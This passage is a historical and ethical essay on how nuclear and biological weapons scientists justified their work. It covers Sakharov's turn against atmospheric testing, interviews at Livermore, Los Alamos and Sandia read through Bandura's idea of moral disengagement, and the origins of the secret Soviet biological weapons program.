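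When Stalin died in March 1953, Sakharov wrote to his wife that he was thinking of the dead man's "humanity." The letter soon embarrassed him. He explained that he had invested so much in making the country strong that he needed to create "an illusory world, to justify myself." Few weapons scientists have described their own moral disengagement so directly. In his account, he formed the beliefs that excused the work after he had begun it. The illusion he meant concerned the goodness of Stalin and the Soviet state. He did not say that he had imagined the American threat, and he never counted his belief in parity among his illusions.

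### Marshal Nedelin's joke

On November 22, 1955, a Soviet bomber dropped a hydrogen bomb whose new design had no practical upper limit on its power. It exploded with the force of 1.6 million tons of TNT. A layer of warm air bent the shock wave back toward the ground, and it struck places the scientists had thought safe. A trench collapsed on a group of soldiers and killed one. A two-year-old girl also died. *Sakharov's turning point* (Wellerstein, 2014) reports that the adults had gone outside to look at the cloud and left her playing in a shelter, which collapsed. The online history says she was at home when the ceiling fell on her.

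Sakharov wrote that he did not hold himself responsible for the two deaths but could not escape "a feeling of complicity." Hundreds of people had prepared the test, and the weather had worsened its effects. He could therefore easily diffuse responsibility for the deaths, but this seems to have only partly relieved his sense of complicity.

At a banquet that evening, Sakharov gave the first toast. He hoped that all their devices would explode as successfully as this one, "but always over test sites and never over cities." The guests fell silent, because he had mentioned what the weapon was for. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the military director of the test, answered with a dirty joke in which an old man prays before an icon to be hardened and guided, and his wife tells him to pray only for hardness, since she can do the guiding herself. Sakharov took the joke to mean that scientists should make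 the weapon and leave its use to the leaders of the Party and the army.

Nedelin was offering Sakharov displacement of responsibility, and more openly than Bandura expects of people in authority. Ten years earlier, both Teller and Oppenheimer's scientific panel had themselves argued for a similar division of labor. Sakharov felt "as if I had been lashed by a whip." He wrote that he had always known who controlled the bomb, but only abstractly, and that the evening "completely altered" his thinking. He may have reacted differently from the other scientists because he had less trust in the people in charge. Leaving a decision to others is comfortable when they seem likely to make it well, and Nedelin had just answered Sakharov's wish to spare cities with a joke.

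Sakharov kept designing bombs for some time after his thinking changed, and in 1956 the government secretly made him a Hero of Socialist Labor for the second time.

### Counting the victims of fallout

In 1957 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet nuclear program, asked Sakharov for an article denouncing the American "clean bomb," a hydrogen bomb that would leave less radioactive debris. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov treated the request as more than a propaganda exercise. "Clean" was an American euphemism, and a Soviet scientist risked little by attacking it. But in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, Sakharov (1958) applied his findings to all nuclear tests, including those of his own bombs.

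Any nuclear explosion releases neutrons, and these turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. The carbon spreads through the atmosphere, the oceans and living things, and exposes everyone to a tiny extra dose of radiation for thousands of years. Sakharov assumed that no dose is completely safe. On this assumption, the number of people harmed depends only on the total dose to humanity, however thinly it is spread:

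victims = population × dose per person × cases per unit of dose

His argument for the assumption was strongest for hereditary disease, because a single ionization can permanently change a gene. For cancer, he relied on the cumulative effects of chemical carcinogens and on leukemia rates among radiologists. He admitted that an effect on immunity was possible but unproven.

| Step | Sakharov's reasoning | Result |
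|---|---|---|
| Neutrons from one megaton | Equivalent to splitting 60 kg of uranium or plutonium; fusion yields about as many per unit of energy | 2.25 × 10²⁶ |
| Radioactive decays | Each carbon-14 atom eventually adds 2 × 10⁻²⁰ decays per gram of carbon | 4.5 × 10⁶ per gram |
| Dose per person | Carbon makes up about 18 percent of body weight | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ roentgen |
| Cases per roentgen | 10⁻⁴ for hereditary disease, tripled to include cancer and other effects | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
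| Victims of carbon-14 | A future population of 30 billion | About 6,600 |
| All victims | Radioactive strontium and cesium add about half as many again | About 10,000 |

The second step does not require tracing the carbon through air and sea, because cosmic rays have always produced carbon-14 at a roughly steady rate and physicists had measured how often it decays in a gram of natural carbon. Dividing that decay rate (0.25 per second) by the rate of production over the whole Earth (about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ atoms per second) gives the lifetime contribution of one atom. The estimate of hereditary risk also uses natural rates. About 2 percent of births involved hereditary disease, and Sakharov attributed 5 percent of those cases to a natural lifetime dose of 10 roentgens, so the risk per roentgen is 0.02 × 0.05 ÷ 10, or 10⁻⁴.

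Countries had by then tested about 50 megatons, which implied some 500,000 victims. Most of the deaths from carbon-14 would occur in the distant future, over about 8,000 years. The figure therefore depends heavily on the assumed future population, which was more than ten times that of 1958. If the population did not grow, carbon-14 would harm only about 600 people per megaton. The assumption that no dose is safe matters even more, because no survey could detect so few extra cases over so long a time. If very small doses are harmless, most of the estimated 500,000 people would not be harmed.

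The estimate has nevertheless held up well. When an American journal reprinted Sakharov's paper in 1990, the physicist Frank von Hippel compared it with newer data. Sakharov had estimated the dose somewhat too high and the risk per unit of dose somewhat too low, and the two errors roughly canceled out.

The end of the paper reads like a reply to advantageous comparison. Defenders of testing pointed out that cosmic rays give people a larger dose of radiation than fallout does. Sakharov answered that two world wars had added less than 10 percent to the century's death rate, and this did not make war normal. Others compared the victims of tests with those of car accidents. He replied that cars improve people's lives and careless drivers can be prosecuted, whereas every test has victims and nobody can be punished, because nobody can prove which deaths it caused. Bandura thinks harm is easiest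 to ignore when it is distant and in the future, but Sakharov considered testing a crime because its victims were untraceable and not yet born.

The publication of Sakharov's paper suited the Soviet government. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had suspended tests in March 1958 and personally approved a popular version of the article for readers abroad. Von Hippel's *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* presents the paper as Sakharov's first public expression of concern about his weapons work, but it was also useful Soviet propaganda at the time. His opposition began to harm him only when Soviet policy changed. He was also fairly isolated. He came to see atmospheric testing as "a crime against humanity," and wrote that his associates did not share this view, though they could follow the arithmetic as well as he could.

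### The tests he could not stop

Khrushchev soon decided to resume testing. Sakharov proposed that designers instead make devices the armed forces could adopt without a test, relying on computers and on experiments that modeled parts of an explosion. He describes the proposal in his *Memoirs*, on a page that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) reproduces. Kurchatov flew to Yalta to persuade Khrushchev not to resume testing, but failed. The Soviet Union resumed tests on September 30, 1958, before both sides stopped later that year.

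On July 10, 1961, Khrushchev told a meeting of nuclear scientists that testing would resume. Sakharov passed him a note warning that this would damage the disarmament talks and restart the arms race. The text he later quoted appealed to peace and Soviet interests but did not mention victims of fallout, perhaps because he thought Khrushchev would care less about them. At dinner Khrushchev lectured him in front of everyone for half an hour. Repeating Nedelin's message, he said, "Leave politics to us – we're the specialists," and told Sakharov to make his bombs and test them.

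Sakharov obeyed, and on October 30 the Soviet Union exploded his team's design, the Tsar Bomb, which remains the most powerful weapon ever tested. He had cut its planned yield of 100 megatons by about half to reduce contamination. Ilkaev writes that only 3 percent of the energy came from fission, and calls the test relatively safe for the environment. By the reasoning of the 1958 paper, the test was not safe, because a bomb with little fission produces about as much carbon-14 per megaton as any other. At 6,600 victims per megaton, a bomb of 50 to 58 megatons would claim between 330,000 and 380,000 victims. Sakharov directed the work even though he knew this better than anyone at the Installation.

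Sakharov then worried that the bomb had no good carrier, since an enemy could easily shoot down a bomber. In a passage quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker*, he recalls proposing a giant nuclear torpedo to destroy ports, which would inevitably have killed a great many people. Rear Admiral Fomin told him that sailors fought armed opponents in open battle and that such mass killing disgusted him. Sakharov felt ashamed and never raised the idea again. He is the only source for this story, which reflects badly on him, and Stalin had endorsed a similar torpedo in 1952, so it is better evidence about Sakharov's conscience than about Soviet weapons. If the story is accurate, Sakharov could still treat the population of a port as a technical matter until a military officer objected, even though he had counted the victims of fallout one by one.

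Sakharov last tried to stop a test in 1962, when his own laboratory, the Installation, and a rival institute had developed nearly identical bombs. A second test would add little to the country's defense but would double the number of victims, so he offered to give up the Installation's test. The rival institute's bomb, tested on September 25, was slightly heavier, and the ministry decided to test both. Sakharov threatened to resign, and the minister replied, "We're not holding you by the throat." Sakharov telephoned Khrushchev, but the minister had the Installation's bomb dropped several hours early, on September 27, before anyone could intervene. Sakharov put his face down on his desk and wept.

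The American Institute of Physics suggests why this defeat affected Sakharov more than the one in 1961. He had trusted Khrushchev, who had exposed Stalin's crimes, and could suppose that Khrushchev knew more about foreign policy, so deferring to him had seemed reasonable. But the second test in 1962 was a technical question on which Sakharov was the expert, and he plainly had no such reason to defer.

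### Staying, and defending the bomb

Sakharov concluded that "you can't sit on two chairs at once," but he stayed in his job and resolved to work for an end to harmful tests. His colleague Viktor Adamsky suggested banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect violations. Sakharov took the idea to the minister, and in August 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty along these lines. He wrote that his initiative had possibly helped.

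Sakharov stayed at the Installation for another five years, partly because he believed that his presence there might be decisive in some future crisis. Almost any insider can give this reason for staying, at any time, because a crisis may always lie ahead. In Sakharov's case the treaty gives it some support, since an outsider could not have taken Adamsky's proposal to the minister.

Sakharov never renounced the bomb itself. Ilkaev quotes Sakharov's last interview, in which he called the early work "practically a war for peace" and said that he had reassessed many things but did not repent of it. Ilkaev's institution has an interest in that verdict, and Sakharov was less confident in his *Memoirs*. He wrote that the balance of terror may have helped prevent a third world war, but "I am not at all sure of this." In the early years, he added, "the question didn't even arise."

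This admission is consistent with his statement that he had no doubts in 1948, since people rarely doubt a justification they have not thought about. It suggests that he first accepted the parity argument without examining it and only later held it as a considered view. He seems to have really weighed the argument by then, because he admitted that he might be wrong and worried about the growing instability of the balance and the waste of the arms race. His later view was also consistent with his campaign against testing. A nuclear deterrent harms nobody if the threat works, but he calculated that each atmospheric test killed people whether or not the threat worked. His proposals for doing without tests would have preserved parity and prevented those deaths.

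Justifying the Soviet bomb by parity means treating the two powers alike, and for a time Sakharov thought that all governments were bad in much the same way. As a dissident, he came to compare the Soviet state to a cancer cell because it was expansionist and crushed dissent. A hydrogen bomb protects such a state as well as restraining its enemies. Sakharov still thought there was much truth in his earlier view, but his doubts about it weaken the case for having armed the Soviet government.

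The London Review of Books' *Patriotic Work*, a review of Sakharov's *Memoirs*, portrays him as "blindly and obsessively absorbed" in making ever more lethal weapons for twenty years. Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos and might have been expected to judge him harshly, thought that Sakharov put human values first. The answers to the four questions support Rotblat's view for the years after 1955, with some exceptions. Sakharov clearly held the standard at issue. In 1948, a few months after joining the project, he condemned his government's mass arrests of innocent people, and in his 1955 toast he hoped that the bomb would never explode over a city. He took the American threat largely on trust but calculated the harm of his work in detail, the opposite of what one would expect from someone looking for an excuse.

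The threat lasted throughout Sakharov's career, so his conduct can't show what he would have done without it. The closest evidence is his response to the second test of 1962. He saw no defensive purpose in it and fought it, even though the bomb was his own laboratory's. The Tsar Bomb counts against him, because he had also objected to that series of tests but then built its largest weapon.

Sakharov's 1958 paper is strong evidence because he wrote its conclusions at the time and could not have added them later. The evidence for the private scenes is weaker. Edward Geist, commenting under Wellerstein's article, judged from declassified Soviet documents that the *Memoirs* are not always reliable. Sakharov's accounts also give different years for the test ban proposal. But he included the torpedo, the medals and the letter mourning Stalin, which he would have had good reason to leave out if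 he were trying to improve his reputation.

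## Interviews at the American nuclear weapons laboratories

Andrei Sakharov explained his bomb work in memoirs written years after he left it. In the 1980s, several researchers interviewed American scientists who were still working on weapons and did not know how the Cold War would end. The Soviet Union collapsed soon afterwards, so the same laboratories also provide evidence of what happened to the scientists' justification for their work when the rival disappeared.

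The researchers disagreed about what they had heard. Debra Rosenthal, a political scientist, and Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist, thought weapons scientists avoided the moral question. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist, thought the scientists had learned an answer to it at work.

### Two years in Livermore

By the 1980s, Los Alamos and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, founded in 1952, both designed nuclear warheads. A third laboratory, Sandia in New Mexico, turned the designs into finished weapons.

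Gusterson had campaigned in San Francisco for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the campaign sent him to debate a Livermore designer at a high school. The designer impressed him. According to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* (1996), he moved to Livermore in 1987 to study the scientists there. He stayed for two years or a little more.

Gusterson had no security clearance, so the cafeteria was the only part of the laboratory he could enter. He recalls in *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?* that he began with one designer, who spent three hours telling him his life story and then gave him the names of five colleagues, who referred him to others. He also shared houses with laboratory employees, went to church most Sundays and joined the laboratory's baseball and basketball teams. He came to know people well, but he never saw them design anything. Because he found scientists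 through referrals, he probably missed some who disliked talking or had few friends at work.

More of the scientists Gusterson met were liberal than conservative, though he had expected right-wing Republicans. Some had protested against the Vietnam War or worked for civil rights. About 70 percent were active Christians, mostly Catholics, Methodists, Presbyterians and Episcopalians. A few evangelicals troubled him more, because they believed that their work served God's plan to dissolve the Earth in fire.

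When the interviewer asked weapons scientists why they had taken the job, most talked about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork and the equipment. The first interviewee, a refugee from North Korea, instead wanted to help fight communism. For the others, the narrative of a threatening rival seems to have made an attractive job acceptable rather than drawn them to it. They believed that nuclear weapons kept the peace and that nobody would ever use them. One believed he had helped save millions of lives by preventing a third world war, and was proud of it. Bandura expects a strong moral justification to produce this kind of self-approval.

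### Choosing nuclear weapons on moral grounds

*Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus, 2002), an interview with Gusterson, describes a Livermore scientist who had protested against the Vietnam War in graduate school and then found few jobs for physicists. He chose nuclear weapons work because he reasoned that any conventional weapons he designed would actually kill people, whereas nuclear weapons would save lives by "strengthening deterrence." In a 2008 interview with the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, Gusterson described a designer, possibly the same man, who thought it would be immoral to work on conventional weapons. Gusterson was struck that this designer felt "morally cleaner" working on a bomb that could destroy a city than he would have felt working on napalm.

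This is an unusual advantageous comparison, because the other weapon is far less destructive. It works only if nuclear weapons prevent enough war to make up for the risk that someone will use them. Let *q* be the chance of a major war without nuclear weapons and *W* the number of deaths in it, and let *p* be the chance of a nuclear war with them and *N* the deaths in that. On average, the weapons save lives only if

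*qW* > *pN*

If a conventional world war would kill 50 million people and a nuclear war 500 million, nuclear weapons reduce expected deaths only if they make war more than ten times less likely. They may have done so, but nobody can know how the Cold War would have gone without them. The designer's view is therefore a defensible judgment about an uncertain question, but he did not treat the question as uncertain. If nobody will ever use the weapons, the probability of nuclear war is zero, and the comparison favors them however many people they could kill.

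That certainty also fits badly with deterrence, which works only if the enemy thinks the weapons might be used. The designer had to assume that Soviet leaders were less sure of American restraint than he was. And even if an arsenal prevents war, the new warhead he was employed to design would not necessarily make war less likely.

### Rosenthal's interviews at Los Alamos and Sandia

Rosenthal, who taught at the University of New Mexico, talked with employees in Los Alamos coffee shops and visited Sandia's weapons store. She published *At the Heart of the Bomb* in 1990. According to Kirkus Reviews, she concluded that secrecy, good equipment, high salaries and sometimes patriotism encouraged employees to deny moral responsibility. The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, has published long extracts from the book, which it presumably chose partly because they are damaging.

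One of these extracts, in LASG's *Personal Ambivalence*, contains a clear example of the rival-threat narrative. An engineer at Los Alamos told Rosenthal that the Russians and the Chinese were "going full tilt." Once she accepted that other countries were doing this work without her Christian ethics, she decided it was acceptable. She added that it had to be done, so she might as well do it properly. Then she remembered thinking, "This is a cop-out." According to Rosenthal, the engineer's own morality forbade justifying immoral means by good ends. The engineer said she saw no conflict between her work and her principles, but that this might be because she did not think about them very deeply.

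Other employees were unsure whether they worked on weapons. Three members of one Sandia group fired an 80-foot gun to test how shock waves affected materials. The technician thought three-quarters of their work concerned weapons, a recently hired scientist guessed 5 percent, and an older colleague insisted that it was all basic research. A building maintenance supervisor at Los Alamos considered himself a weapons worker, although he had never seen a bomb. One Sandia engineer spread responsibility further by saying that "the guy who delivers the mail to the lab is also responsible." This is an example of diffusion of responsibility, but the mail carrier's contribution does not reduce the engineer's share.

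LASG's *Work Atmosphere* describes a young physicist called Jerry who had moved from Los Alamos to Sandia. At Los Alamos, it had bothered him that he needed to connect his research with weapons to get funding. It bothered him less at Sandia, where his managers made the connection for him, although his microchips still went into weapons. He did not think he could work in a design group, which seemed "a little too close to pulling the trigger," though he admitted that he saw only a moral difference, not an intellectual one. An engineer at Sandia turned down what he called a dream job after concluding that its results would go into bombs. He told Rosenthal, "It's a bomb factory," but he stayed at Sandia. Many of her interviewees likewise ruled out some of their laboratory's work but stayed.

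### The language of deterrence

Carol Cohn studied the civilian strategists who develop theories about nuclear weapons, not the scientists who design them. In the summer of 1984 she attended a two-week workshop for college teachers, then spent a year at a university center for defense studies, listening to lectures and interviewing graduate students at different stages of their training. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987), Cohn reports that she liked many of the strategists and found them decent, which made their conversation more puzzling.

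Strategists called dead civilians "collateral damage" and attacks on cities "countervalue attacks." Warheads were "reentry vehicles," and the pattern in which they landed was a "footprint." The strategists laughed at President Reagan for naming the MX missile "the Peacekeeper," evidently recognizing the euphemism, but they called it a "damage limitation weapon."

Cohn came to think that plainer words would not solve the problem, because the theory behind them was about weapons and left people out. Her best example is a 1985 magazine article by the columnist Charles Krauthammer about a world in which every missile carries one warhead. If it takes two warheads to destroy an enemy missile in its silo, an attacker uses two missiles to destroy one. Krauthammer concluded that "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed." A missile with *n* warheads can destroy *n*/2 enemy missiles, so one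 with ten warheads can destroy five. Strategists said such missiles created an "incentive" to strike first.

The arithmetic is correct, and anyone who wants to prevent a nuclear war has good reason to know which weapons might tempt a leader to start one. But the country that is supposedly better off has just suffered perhaps a thousand nuclear explosions. The calculation leaves out the dead because it has a narrower purpose, and it is a mistake to use the result to judge which country is worse off.

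The language also changed Cohn. When she asked questions in ordinary English, the strategists treated her as ignorant, so she learned their vocabulary. She found it fun to use and became less afraid of nuclear war. Eventually she could discuss the weapons for days without thinking about the people they would burn. In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, Larkin (2025) describes a similar change in herself as a nuclear scholar. She has caught herself feeling frustrated with outsiders who recoil from the jargon. But she once saw nuclear professionals come close to a fistfight over civilian deaths in a "limited" nuclear exchange, so the language does not reliably suppress moral feeling.

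The scientists who designed the bombs also used euphemisms. Gusterson told Caldicott that they always called a bomb a "device" and described the people it burned as "carbonized." These terms hid nothing from colleagues, who knew exactly what they meant, whereas "gadget" had some use as a code word at wartime Los Alamos.

### Psychic numbing

For *The Genocidal Mentality* (1990), Lifton and the sociologist Eric Markusen interviewed physicists and retired admirals. They compared nuclear weapons professionals with the Nazi doctors whom Lifton had studied earlier. A 1990 Kirkus review describes the book's two main ideas as psychic numbing, which means ceasing to feel, and doubling, which means separating a murderous self from a humane one. In *The Nazi Doctors*, Lifton had imagined a physicist who loves his family and hates violence but develops a "nuclear-weapons self." This second self makes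 the weapons and argues that the country needs them to counter Soviet ones.

Kirkus Reviews found the Nazi comparison overblown. The doctors harmed people in front of them, whereas the physicists designed weapons they hoped would never be used. The concept of doubling also seems unnecessary, because Bandura's theory explains the same behavior without a second self.

Hans Bethe, who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, objected to looking for the explanation in psychology. In *The genocidal mentality*, a review of the book, Bethe (1990) argued that politics had probably mattered most, because fear of a German bomb and then of a Soviet hydrogen bomb had led to the weapons. This explains why governments wanted them and why many scientists of Bethe's generation joined, but it explains less about the Livermore scientists of the 1980s, who seldom gave politics as their reason for taking the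 job.

Numbing is also hard to test. Gusterson's interviewees told him they had no nightmares about nuclear war. Lifton regarded their confidence that nobody would use the weapons as a form of denial, but people with good reason to be confident would also have no nightmares.

### Avoidance or training

Gusterson argued that new employees gradually became weapons scientists through the laboratory's routines. In a passage of his book *Nuclear Rites* reproduced by LASG, he wrote that this process shaped "their fears, their joys, and their excitements" as well as their beliefs. Security checks and secrecy set the scientists apart from outsiders and made them loyal to one another. Through nuclear tests, they then learned to feel in control. A leading designer might spend 18 months preparing a test, predict the size of the explosion and see the prediction come true. According to *Inside the Bomb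 Factory*, MIT Technology Review's 1997 review of the book, Gusterson thought each success also made deterrence seem controllable, though a successful test shows only that the bomb works.

The two readings lead to different predictions.

| Evidence | If scientists avoid the question | If they learn an ethic |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about morality | Hesitant or inconsistent | Ready, and similar from one person to the next |
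| Time at the laboratory | Doubts remain, but people stop mentioning them | Doubts and fears fade |
| Seeing a weapon's effects | Distress | Little change |
| Loss of the enemy | A new excuse | The same ethic, applied to another country |

On the first point, each side may be right about different employees. The designers Gusterson interviewed gave ready answers. Rosenthal found that people in design groups readily said 95 to 100 percent of their work was on weapons, and that those who hesitated were mostly people whose work was less directly connected with bombs. Designers can hardly deny working on weapons, so they need a reason for doing it, while someone who tests materials can stay vague about whether the work is for weapons.

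The decline in fear over time supports Gusterson's interpretation. He had often dreamed about nuclear war, but the dreams stopped after he had spent years among the scientists. Both he and Cohn became less afraid, although neither had built a weapon and so had no guilt about one to suppress. Familiarity alone seems to reduce fear, so a designer can be calm without being morally disengaged. But nobody followed a group of new designers through their careers, and those who stayed uneasy may have left.

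The third point gives some support to Rosenthal and Lifton. Gusterson compared three scientists who had watched nuclear explosions above ground. One called the result "very spectacular." Another had a heavy feeling and lasting misgivings. The third crouched in terror and wet himself, and this experience eventually led him to stop working on nuclear weapons. He already knew the physics, so the experience changed only how the danger felt to him. Testing moved underground after 1963, and later designers saw only needles moving on their instruments.

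Gusterson and Rosenthal agreed that people at the laboratories rarely discussed ethics with one another. Gusterson's interviewees repeatedly told him he was lucky to have found them, because they thought about the ethics of their work and their colleagues did not. Either they misjudged their colleagues or they flattered themselves. Rosenthal could therefore have been right that people never discussed ethics, but wrong to infer that nobody thought about it.

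Hugh DeWitt's account falls between the two readings. He had been a theoretical physicist at Livermore since 1957, though he never designed a weapon, and he became a public critic of the laboratory in the mid-1970s. In *At Peace With the Bomb* (1989), he gives his colleagues' usual explanation: "We work on nuclear weapons so that they will never be used." Most considered this sufficient. They gave little thought to how anyone might use a warhead and left such matters to leaders in Washington, which is displacement of responsibility. DeWitt thought that many top managers were hawks who saw the Soviet Union as a permanent threat, and that people who disagreed with them did not rise to high positions. This would explain why a laboratory with so many liberals still spoke to Congress mainly about the Soviet danger. The managers had to ask for money, so they needed the rival-threat narrative more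 than the designers did.

If Gusterson is right, several of Bandura's mechanisms become less important. Diffusion of responsibility hardly fits a designer who regards a test as his own achievement, and attribution of blame does little to explain people who were not especially hostile to the Soviet Union. Moral justification still applies, but as a shared belief that may be true. Dahl and Waltzer's objection therefore applies fully, since calling this belief disengagement assumes that it is wrong. The *MIT Technology Review* article, whose writer had also written a book about nuclear workers, makes the opposite complaint, that Gusterson hid behind theory to avoid saying whether the designers were right.

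Gusterson observed both euphemism and distortion of consequences, so both are present on either reading. He found that most scientists mentioned the human effects of their bombs only in passing. They treated the body as "a set of components" that blast and glass would strike, which is also a mild form of dehumanization. Belief in deterrence does not require any of this. A nuclear threat deters because the weapon would burn people, so a designer who believes in deterrence should be able to say so plainly. All technical fields use jargon, but avoiding this one subject suggests that belief in deterrence was not quite enough to make the scientists comfortable with their work.

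### After the Soviet Union

DeWitt predicted in 1989 that Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms might turn the laboratories into "dinosaurs." The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Livermore's scientists told Gusterson that they felt thrown away, and one put a sign on his office door offering to work for food. They mourned the end of testing and worried about their jobs. A scientist who had done the work only because of the Soviet threat might also have felt relief.

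In the 1980s, Livermore's managers insisted that they could not guarantee aging weapons without testing them. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer there, publicly argued that experienced designers could keep the weapons reliable by rebuilding them. Gusterson's Institute for Advanced Study essay *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes a meeting in May 1993 at which the energy secretary made the laboratory directors debate Kidder and two other physicists. On the second afternoon, one director offered to manage without tests if the laboratories kept the same funding. The resulting program, stockpile stewardship, used lasers, X-ray machines and supercomputers to study the weapons. Its budget began at $4.5 billion a year and later passed $8 billion. In a talk, Gusterson said the country was by then spending more on nuclear weapons research than its Cold War average.

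The managers' reversal suggests that their earlier technical claim had depended partly on what the laboratories needed. It is weaker evidence about the designers' belief in deterrence, because Russia still had thousands of nuclear weapons and the belief had never depended on communism. Most of Gusterson's interviewees also thought that countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea lacked the maturity to be trusted with the bomb, so they already had other threats in mind. In this respect they resembled Sakharov more than Rotblat. Such a general justification may be sincere, but hardly any event could show a scientist that it no longer applies.

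Weapons scientists have recently explained their work in much the same way. Scoles (2025), in an extract from the book *Countdown*, reports that scientists at all three laboratories defend deterrence in strikingly similar language, repeating phrases such as "a credible deterrent." Gusterson's account predicts this shared wording, though Rosenthal had dismissed similar phrases as platitudes. Officials now worry about China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorists, and also about the age of the American weapons, which is a concern even without an enemy. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Voices of deterrence* (2024), a collection of staff statements in the laboratory's own magazine, the director, Thom Mason, starts with the attraction of the work, as the Livermore scientists did in the 1980s. He describes his love of applied physics and remarks that nothing is more applied than nuclear weapons.

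### How well the scientists' reasons hold up

These interviews are less affected by hindsight than memoirs, because most of the scientists spoke while the Soviet threat still existed. But the scientists were talking to outsiders about secret work, and no private letters or diaries are available for comparison. Their least flattering remarks, such as the engineer's admission that her reasoning was a cop-out, are the most credible.

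Many interviewees held a moral standard that the weapons seemed to violate. The Vietnam protester would not make weapons that killed people, and the Sandia engineer gave up a job he wanted. Others may have had weaker objections, and so less need for moral disengagement. One scientist told Rosenthal that a neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation, was ethically no different from a rifle, and a hydrogen bomb designer's only regret was that he had never seen an above-ground test.

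The scientists' conduct after 1991 does not settle whether the threat was a reason for their work or an excuse for it. Most of the work continued, but Russia also still had its arsenal. The third witness to the tests did leave, but he left because a bomb had frightened him, not because the threat had changed.

The weakest part of their case is how little they examined the threat. It was public knowledge that the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. It was harder to judge whether building more American ones made the world safer, which depended partly on whether the two countries could agree to stop. In Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, both had promised to negotiate an end to the arms race. The text was public, but Gusterson found in the late 1980s and early 1990s that most people at the laboratories had not heard of this promise. One warhead designer told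 him flatly that it did not exist, so Gusterson mailed him a photocopy of the treaty.

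## The secret Soviet biological weapons program

Soviet biological weapons scientists, unlike most of the American weapons scientists Gusterson asked, knew what their country had promised by treaty. Officers of the KGB, the state security service, told new scientists that a treaty banned biological weapons, and that the Americans had also signed it but were breaking it. The accusation was false, but the scientists could not check it.

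The main witness is Ken Alibek, formerly Kanatjan Alibekov, a Kazakh army doctor who became the second-ranking official in the program's civilian arm. He fled to the United States in 1992 and told his story in *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999).

### A ban without inspections

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on April 10, 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. For the next two decades, no other treaty banned an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, according to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013).

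In Article I, each country promises "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective use. It makes the same promise about weapons designed to spread them. The wording leaves little room for the legal arguments that Germany used to defend poison gas, and it does not let a country build the weapons because a rival has.

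Britain had wanted stricter rules. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* reports that a 1969 British draft also banned research aimed at producing the weapons, and that an earlier British paper proposed opening suspicious research to international investigation. American and Soviet diplomats left the word "research" out of the treaty's final text. The New York Review of Books notes that the treaty has no efficient mechanism for verifying compliance.

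Legal defensive research differed from illegal offensive research mainly in intent. American policy after 1969 even allowed research into offensive aspects of biological agents if defense required it. Soviet officials therefore could not rule out an American weapons program by looking at American research. Similarly, a junior Soviet scientist could not always tell from his own experiments whether his work was defensive. Large-scale production is easier to judge, because defense does not require tons of a disease agent.

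The Soviet Union hid much of its program inside Biopreparat, outwardly a state pharmaceutical agency. Alibek told Congress in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (1998) that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities there, and that the whole program employed more than 60,000 people. He was a colonel but never wore his uniform, and he carried two sets of identity papers, one describing him as a civilian.

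The program was more strictly compartmentalized than the Soviet nuclear program because biological weapons were about to become illegal. Zilinskas writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions.

### How the American threat helped to raise money

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist and adviser to the Politburo, did more than any other scientist to persuade the government to expand the program. Soviet biology was far behind the West around 1970 because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for decades. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov concluded that the quickest way to catch up was to promote the military uses of genetic engineering. A possibly apocryphal saying attributed to Ovchinnikov is that the Party would not pay for ten new medicines,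 "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." He could also argue convincingly that the Americans were likely to use genetic engineering for weapons.

Several former weapons scientists said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in the weapons and wanted power and money for the scientists he favored. If they were right, the rival-threat narrative began partly as an argument for funding, which is how managers at Livermore later used it. Ovchinnikov may also have justified the program to himself as a way to rescue Soviet biology, a moral reason that did not involve the Americans.

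The officials he persuaded may have believed in the American threat. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the fullest history of the program, found that American intelligence had encouraged the belief. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes their book, the United States ran a deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied it had a clandestine biological weapons program. They call this "a horrendous mistake." In a passage quoted in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they write that the false belief "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, also asks whether American intelligence was too clever in deceiving the Soviets.

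Soviet officials also interpreted American behavior by the standards of their own country. In 1970 an American army journal published an article about weapons that would affect only certain ethnic groups. A similar article in a Soviet journal would almost always have signaled official approval, so Soviet readers probably assumed that this one did too.

Soviet officials also had evidence against an American program. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a delegation to former American weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known from raw reports that the American program had ended. This is hard to reconcile with his and Leitenberg's account of the deception campaign, because the raw reports would have included false American ones. Some leaders may have known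 the truth while others were fooled. The 2012 history leaves open why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons.

### Five minutes with the KGB

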